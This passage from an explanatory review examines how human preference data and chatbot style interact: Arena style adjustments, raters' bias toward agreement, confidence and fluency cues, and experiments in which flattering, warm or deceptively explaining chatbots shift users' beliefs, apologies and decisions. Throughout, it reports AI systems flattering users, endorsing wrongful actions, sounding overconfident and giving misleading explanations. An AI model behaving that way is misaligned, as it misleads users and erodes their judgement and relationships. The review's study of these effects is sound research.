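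LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, so a lead of one unit on the common scale raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to about 56%. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. Formatting had looked more important when the regression left out length, with a weight of 0.111 for lists, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

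Five models shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking. Adjusting for style spread them out:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

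Style made a large difference to some models' positions but did not change the whole ranking. The top model stayed first, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

An adjusted rank is still an imperfect measure of quality. A model that works through the steps of a reasoning problem will write a longer answer and is more likely to get it right. If voters prefer that answer because it is correct, the regression may attribute some of their preference to length and so penalise the model for reasoning well. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

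Tone is even harder to separate from content. In April 2025, LMArena extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, using a language model to sort answers into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that positive tones had small positive weights, neutral and negative tones had small negative ones, and emoji had almost no effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The adjustment lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which LMArena describes as known for their emotional appeal.

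The post's examples show why these figures are hard to interpret. Its example of a "very negative" tone is a blunt but correct reply to a nonsensical question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Its "negative" example answers a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The reply says that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter could reject that answer for being wrong, and the regression would count the vote against its tone.

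### When people are right to prefer length or agreement

An experiment could test whether people overvalue length. Researchers would add useless sentences to an answer and ask raters to choose between the original and the padded version. If raters preferred the padded version, they would be rewarding length that didn't make the answer more useful. Even large vote logs can't show this on their own, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. Hosking and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by using hidden instructions to control the wording, but those instructions changed the answers' content as well as their style.

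Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the user was right when they measured agreement in three datasets of human choices: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, which contains judgements from people in five countries. A language model first assessed whether the user's claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a test on 299 answers, the model's labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

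The researchers calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. In hh-rlhf, for instance, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The table shows how this gap varied with the user's claim.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
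|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The hh-rlhf figures partly change how to interpret the earlier Anthropic result, which came from the same dataset. Crowdworkers favoured agreement, but much of that preference appeared when the user was right, and it was small on invalid moral claims. Arena voters, by contrast, favoured agreement most on invalid moral claims. That preference grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when the claim was consequential, a pattern that usefulness explains poorly.

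Arena voters write their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that people are more lenient when the mistake is their own. The result does not confirm the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. On Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been longer or better written. Sorting by validity separates deserved from undeserved agreement, the most important distinction, but does not control for these other differences.

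Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They also point out that if users in a dataset are mostly right, raters will mostly reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model may learn to favor agreement whether or not the user is right.

A preference for agreement in the data need not be the main source of a model's sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after training on preferences.

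### Mistakes that raters share

Developers can collect several judgements of each comparison and average them or take a majority vote. This works well against mistakes that raters make independently, because errors in one direction tend to cancel errors in the other, but it does not remove a mistake that most raters share.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the more flattering one. With more raters, the share who choose it settles at 60% instead of the correct 50%. A majority vote increases the bias. A panel of five picks the flattering answer 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* suggests combining more people's preferences as one way to reduce sycophancy. That should help when most raters recognize a misconception, but it would make the false answer win more reliably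 when most of them are fooled.

Measuring agreement among raters does not reveal the problem either, because raters who all miss the same error still agree. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers scored 0.64 on a standard measure of agreement about factual errors, where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered good. Yet in the second experiment, crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found. A shared mistake could be exposed only by comparing the ratings with something outside the pool of raters, such as an answer key or a careful expert check.

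The work itself may be one cause of raters' shared mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Many raters work for the same contractors under similar conditions, so their preferences could shift together. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters.

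Its calculations show how such a shift would affect the model's answers. If strain affects 20% of judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer in those cases, overall preference for that answer rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives the validating answer a reward advantage of about 0.12. At β = 10, that would more than triple the odds of the model giving the validating answer rather than the alternative.

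Correlation between raters also makes the three-point shift harder to measure precisely, though it doesn't change the shift's size. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters who produce RLHF data.

The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. They plan a pilot study on successive versions of Tülu 3, which Yang and colleagues also tested. GPT-4o wrote some of the answers used in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning and also judged preference comparisons for it. Tülu 3 could therefore have acquired a bias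 that GPT-4o had learned from its own raters before Tülu 3's preference training began.

The pilot would test only whether the proposed measures can detect a validating style in a model's answers. To find out whether strain changes what raters choose, researchers would need companies' records of individual raters over time, or an experiment that assigns raters to different working conditions.

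## Experiments on fluent, confident and warm wording

Unlike vote logs, experiments can separate the effect of an answer's style from the effect of its content by giving different people the same answer in different words. They are most informative when the answer is wrong, because a style that makes people believe wrong answers leaves them worse off.

### Ease and confidence as cues to truth

Psychologists studied how presentation affects belief long before chatbots existed. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements on a white background, some in black and some in hard-to-read yellow. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, but judged the yellow ones true only at chance.

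*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the usual explanation, which is that people have learned from experience that statements which are easy to take in tend to be true, so they use this ease, or processing fluency, as a cue. Repetition and clear speech also make statements seem truer. *Illusory implications* describes the psychologist Gilbert's rival account, in which people believe any idea at first and must then make an effort to reject it. That account doesn't by itself explain why the colour of the ink would affect how true a statement seems.

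A confident tone may work as a similar cue, and relying on it is sensible when confident answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and sounds sure on 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Its sure-sounding answers are right 88% of the time (63 of 72), and its hesitant ones are right 25% of the time (7 of 28). A user who believes the sure answers and checks the rest will do well. But if the same chatbot sounds sure about everything, its tone doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who still takes a sure tone to mean 88% accuracy will be relying on answers that are right only 70% of the time.

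Training a chatbot on people's approval could make it express less uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined preference data and found that people were biased against uncertain wording. The public models they tested seldom expressed uncertainty, even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

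### What people infer from an explanation

A language model assigns a probability to the answer it chooses, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on a range of academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In two experiments, 301 people read the models' explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

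One measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained much information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

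People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but this result depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They aimed for an even spread from low to high model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% of the selected questions right. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

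In the second experiment, the researchers varied the stated confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated confidence. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version.

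This is better evidence about length than the correlations in preference data, because the researchers assigned the length. However, the long versions gave more reasons, since they did not just pad a fixed explanation. Participants also estimated accuracy instead of saying which version they liked.

Stated confidence strongly affected people's judgements. To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the two agreed. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy.

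But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

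### Hedging and the option of not knowing

Hedged wording does not help if it makes people doubt correct and incorrect answers equally. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a system's stated confidence influenced whether people thought it was correct, but that the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Users who can see how often a chatbot is right may therefore rely less on its tone, though on many questions users never learn whether the answer was right.

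Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested this in an experiment with about 200 people. On a seven-point scale, average confidence in the resulting decisions was 5.78 with an explanation of the system's uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict and 5.78 with no explanation, differences well within what chance could produce. People were about 0.1 points more confident when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

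Whether the AI gives an answer at all may matter more than how the answer is worded. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. When they had access to AI advice that was usually wrong, they almost never declined. They gave more wrong answers and were more confident in them. When accuracy earned no reward, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they could have answered correctly on their own.

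The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. This fits the idea that people treat fluency as a cue to truth, but to test their suggestion, the researchers would have to compare fluent advice with equally wrong advice that is clumsily worded.

Brief conversations can also produce a large rise in confidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people had conversations averaging 1.2 minutes with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. The researchers saved questions that people felt unsure about for the final conversation, and average confidence on those questions rose from 21% to 76%. Because these questions were picked for their unusually low ratings, confidence would likely have risen somewhat anyway, but probably not by 55 points.

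### Misleading explanations and overlooked errors

An explanation can lead people to a false conclusion even if each fact in it is true. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that blames climate change on vaccine production and names two real manufacturing processes as evidence. Nothing suggests that these processes cause significant emissions.

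In their experiment, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave them feedback, which was misleading about half the time, and they could then revise their rating. One group saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the other saw the label followed by a short explanation written by GPT-3.

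| Misleading feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label caused most of the harm, and the explanation added to it. The researchers prompted GPT-3 to justify the wrong verdict and then selected coherent explanations, so the figures may overstate the effect of a typical wrong explanation.

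The title's comparison with honest explanations is less well supported. Danry and colleagues measured how far ratings moved in either direction and found that misleading explanations moved them about 0.3 to 0.4 points further than honest ones. But this difference could appear even if both kinds of explanation were equally convincing, because people who start out roughly right have more room to move away from the truth than towards it. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a misleading one.

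Misleading explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they did not logically support their conclusion. A higher score on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people against misleading explanations. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also reported that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it more after a misleading explanation.

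That version included trivia as well as headlines, and one printed example has the answer backwards. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labelled the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. Experiments on false beliefs need a reliable answer key, although the headline results do not depend on this item.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) examined errors that ChatGPT made without being told to. The researchers gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% of the answers verbose. In a separate user study, participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because these were comprehensive and well phrased.

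The 52% figure is out of date because current models are far better at programming. The 39% figure is more relevant here, but the study did not test the same errors in plainer wording, so some may have been hard to spot in any style.

### Warmth training and the model's own errors

A warm model could mislead people by making more errors or by making people more willing to believe its errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the first possibility in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took ChatGPT's replies from about 1,600 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content and factual accuracy unchanged. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

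The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets of test questions. The increase in error rate ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions, and averaged 7.4. (The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract do not describe this average.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

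Any further training might damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models maintained their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. The likely cause is therefore warmth, or something that accompanies it in the rewritten replies. Instructing an ordinary model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

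The models learned by imitation, with no reward from human raters, so the experiment does not show that training on approval has this effect. But it suggests that if people reward a warm tone, training on their approval might indirectly make a model less accurate, even if nobody prefers a wrong answer to a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from human conversation that kindness and candour often conflict.

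### Whether people believe a warm chatbot more

Experiments on people have less consistent results. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with four options and an answer from a chatbot. The chatbot answered half of them correctly. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers with emojis, emotional language, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line.

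When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high in the warm group (p = 0.03). Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of agreement to about 67%. The increase was almost as large when the chatbot was right, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

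The warm group was not significantly less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Some people may have switched from one wrong option to the chatbot's wrong option, which increases agreement without reducing accuracy. The estimates also adjust for ratings people gave after answering, such as how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Warmth could have influenced those ratings, so the result is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups would be.

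A second experiment by the same team had results in the opposite direction. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional flood barrier. Participants read an expert assessment and decided whether to approve the experts' recommended budget. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it related its explanations to their job or hobbies.

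The neutral assistant without personal references reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and personal references alone had a similar effect. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. Warmth did not significantly change trust or decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

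Yazan and colleagues offer several untested explanations. Emojis may make an assistant seem less competent on a serious topic, and praise may make people suspect an attempt to persuade them. The neutral assistant already scored above the midpoint of the scale for warmth, so there may have been little room to raise that score. The 7-point reduction was smaller than the effects the experiment could reliably detect, so the result needs replication.

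Earlier results are mixed too. Yazan and colleagues cite Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), who found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, and Xiao and colleagues (2024), who found that warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. The evidence that warmth training makes models less accurate is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that a warm tone makes people more gullible. Greetings and emojis are also a minimal form of warmth, so results based on them may not apply well to an AI companion that someone has talked to for months.

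### Sources, checking and knowledge

People can use better cues than style if an answer provides them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. The researchers caution that broken links or worthless sources would presumably not help.

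Explanations are most useful when readers can check the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several tasks. In one, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people given explanations did best at both following right predictions and overriding wrong ones, probably because an LSAT question contains the information needed to test an argument about it.

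The first warmth experiment also tracked who looked things up. Participants had a web search button, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more pages were not significantly more accurate. This was a hard test because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions with misleading search results and taken the chatbot's wrong answers from those results. Checking worked better in a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), which Yazan and colleagues describe. In that experiment, web searches reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with AI still did worse overall than people without it.

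Paying attention to accuracy can also help. According to *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, repetition does not make statements seem truer if people focus on accuracy when they first read them. This focus may not protect them against every cue, because participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were explicitly estimating accuracy and still trusted longer explanations more.

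Knowledge has not consistently helped. In the first warmth experiment, people who felt familiar with a topic were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, while people who said they understood chatbots well were more accurate. In the flood-barrier experiment, however, people who rated their understanding of AI highly were more likely to follow the assistant. These are all self-ratings, which may partly measure confidence. A test of real expertise would have to measure people's knowledge before they see the chatbot's answer.

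## Experiments on people who are flattered by a chatbot

Other experiments have tested chatbots that go beyond a warm tone and tell users they are right. Most participants brought their own quarrels, political opinions or decisions to the conversation. In several experiments, people became more convinced of their own view. In the broadest experiment, a flattering chatbot moved people's decisions away from their first inclination.

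### How often chatbots side with the user

Before testing people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorse something a user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers calculated the share of approvals among responses that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action.

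| Material | Human responses | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or irresponsible actions | Not measured | 47% |

Models affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than humans did, though the published summary gives the difference as 49%. In the appendix to a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a rate of 39% for human advice and rates of 77% to 94% for the models. The average gap is 48 points, which means the models endorsed users 124% more often in relative terms. The gap on the Reddit posts was 51 points. The figure of 49 seems to be an average of these two gaps, since Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives it for both collections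 together.

These rates leave out most of the responses, because 69% of the human responses to the advice questions, and 57% to 86% of the responses from the different models, neither explicitly approved nor disapproved. Out of all responses, the models explicitly approved in 11% to 40%, depending on the model, and humans in 12%. The models explicitly disapproved in only 2% to 7%, and humans in 19%. Much of the gap therefore comes from how seldom the models disapprove, and some models approve no more often than people do. The human advice came mostly from top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than what a friend would say.

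The Reddit comparison also needs careful interpretation. Humans score 0% because the researchers picked posts that the community had condemned. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have sided with the poster half the time. When the models answered in their own words, the average rose slightly, to 56%. The chatbots clearly did not share the community's judgement of these posts, but the test can't show whether they were flattering the posters or were confused.

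### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts described on Reddit, where users had blamed the poster. In one conflict, a man told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. Participants read an AI reply that said the poster either was or was not in the wrong.

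In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They instructed both to stay polite and empathetic.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they thought they were and how good the AI's response was. They also said whether they should apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour, and the researchers averaged these answers into a score for willingness to make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering AI than with the critical one, in points on scales that run to seven.

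| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
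| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real conflicts, people who talked to the flattering version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read. All of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

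Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of the people who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although no message reached a real person.

In the first experiment, the researchers also varied the tone. A warm, human-like style made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, which fits the weak and mixed effects of warmth in other experiments. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted it more and rated it higher, but flattery swayed people just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Labeling advice as AI-generated would therefore offer little protection.

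In the real conflicts, fewer than 10% of the flattering version's messages asked the participant to consider how the other person might see things, a much smaller share than for the critical version. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the flattering version's narrow focus on the user is one reason people became less willing to apologise. They did not test this explanation, for instance by adding the other person's perspective to an otherwise flattering reply.

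Participants may also have failed to recognise the flattery. According to Stanford's announcement, people reported that both kinds of AI were objective at the same rate. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from free-text answers rather than a rating scale. Participants described their impression of the AI, and the researchers counted how many mentioned that it was objective or unbiased. Only 7% of the flattering group and 8% of the critical group did so, and the rest gave no opinion on its objectivity. The second experiment provides better evidence, because flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser more objective.

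### A critic as the comparison

The experiments compare an AI that took the user's side with one that took the other side, so they can't show how far either moved people from the view they would have held without AI. The reported percentages imply that people who discussed a real conflict rated themselves at about 5.2 with the flattering version and 4.2 with the critical one. If they would have chosen 4.7 on their own, each version moved them by half a point. If they would have chosen 5.2, flattery had no effect and criticism caused the whole difference.

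Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral version would have been hard to build.

It is also unclear whose judgement became worse in the real conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked for situations in which either party might have a point. The critical version condemned everyone, including participants who had done little wrong, so some of the extra willingness to apologise may have been misplaced. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because a community had at least judged the author to be at fault.

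Later work did use a neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) ran each of GPT-4o's replies through the model again to remove any validating language. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a flattering AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and did not become worse at taking the other person's perspective.

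This suggests that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured. It does not directly contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right or refusing to apologise.

### Political opinions and self-image

Flattery can also strengthen people's political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans stated their view on gun control and how certain they were of it, then had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate the views of one group and to question those of another. A third group talked to GPT-4o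 without special instructions, and a fourth discussed cats and dogs with it. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

People who talked to the validating chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, and those who talked to the questioning one became less so. The validating chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits. People tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. That would make flattery hard to correct, because people distrust the source that might correct them.

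According to a summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), chatbots without special instructions did not change people's attitudes in these experiments. The results therefore show what a chatbot can do when told to validate the user, and give no sign that an ordinary chatbot had the same effect in a short political discussion.

The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation, which flattering answers usually combine. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed, without giving facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. If this holds elsewhere, removing validation from a chatbot's answers would make it less pleasant but do little to stop it from entrenching people's opinions.

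The effect on self-image has been less consistent. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering AI for three weeks did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person than people who talked to a neutral AI. They were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above the particular people in their lives, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.08). The conversations were about personal advice, so the flattery may have been less relevant to the traits being rated, or its effect may fade over time.

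### Three weeks of personal advice

That study is the main experimental evidence on the effects of repeated flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI at all. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because approval is most likely to do harm in such cases.

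People in the flattering group felt more understood than those in the neutral group, felt better after each conversation, and more often intended to follow the AI's advice. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the AI had no memory of earlier conversations. People in the flattering group did not become more certain of their views than those in the neutral group, and their willingness to admit the limits of their knowledge did not change.

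The clearest effects were on how participants felt about other people. Every group preferred advice from close friends and family to advice from their AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. The flattering group was also less satisfied with their social life, at 5.51 against 5.70. They spent as much time with others as before, so they seem to have enjoyed that time less. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and a statistical analysis linked this to their lower satisfaction.

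Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The researchers had also listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so that finding needs replication. An effect of this size could still matter if it grew over years of use, but we can't tell from this study whether it would grow or level off.

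### Decisions with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested how a chatbot's advice compares with no advice, using 1,510 American adults and 30 decision tasks. Participants did things like divide money with a stranger, invest in a fund, estimate a tax bill or say how strongly they supported a policy. In 24 of the tasks, the choice could affect real payments. The tasks came from an existing collection, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

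Each participant made ten of these decisions. They read the task, said which way they were leaning, and then did one of three things:

- made the decision straight away;
- talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2;
- talked with a version of the same chatbot that had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

Everyone went through all three conditions on different tasks, so differences between people can't explain the results.

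The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic. In all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised. Sixty-two percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% when the chatbot was given the extra instruction.

The researchers tested how this affected decisions by comparing people who leaned towards a higher choice, such as giving more money, with people who leaned towards a lower one. They call the difference between the two groups' average choices polarisation. If flattery entrenches people's leanings, a conversation should increase polarisation.

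| Condition | Change among people leaning high | Change among people leaning low | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | – | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the groups by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its original size. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was not significantly different from the gap without a conversation.

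Flattery did influence people, since the extra instruction undid most of the narrowing. But Conlon and Schwardmann think that useful information from the ordinary chatbot outweighed its flattery. In one conversation, a participant was inclined to sign up for many paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could raise their earnings, but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected. Someone inclined to do many jobs has probably already thought about the money, so they may learn more from the one warning than from several supporting arguments.

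The evidence supports this account fairly well. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the change in people's choices better than agreement or flattering language did. Similarly, one-sided facts mattered more than validation for political opinions. Neither longer deliberation nor a backlash against flattery explained the narrowing. If people had been reacting against flattery, more flattery would have produced more narrowing.

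The more sycophantic version reduced errors less than the ordinary one did, though this difference was not always statistically significant. The more sycophantic version also made people more certain that they had decided well.

A smaller gap is also not always an improvement. If someone who leaned towards keeping their money gives a little more of it to a stranger, we can't say that they made a better decision. For tasks like this, the experiment shows only that the chatbot did not entrench people in their initial leanings.

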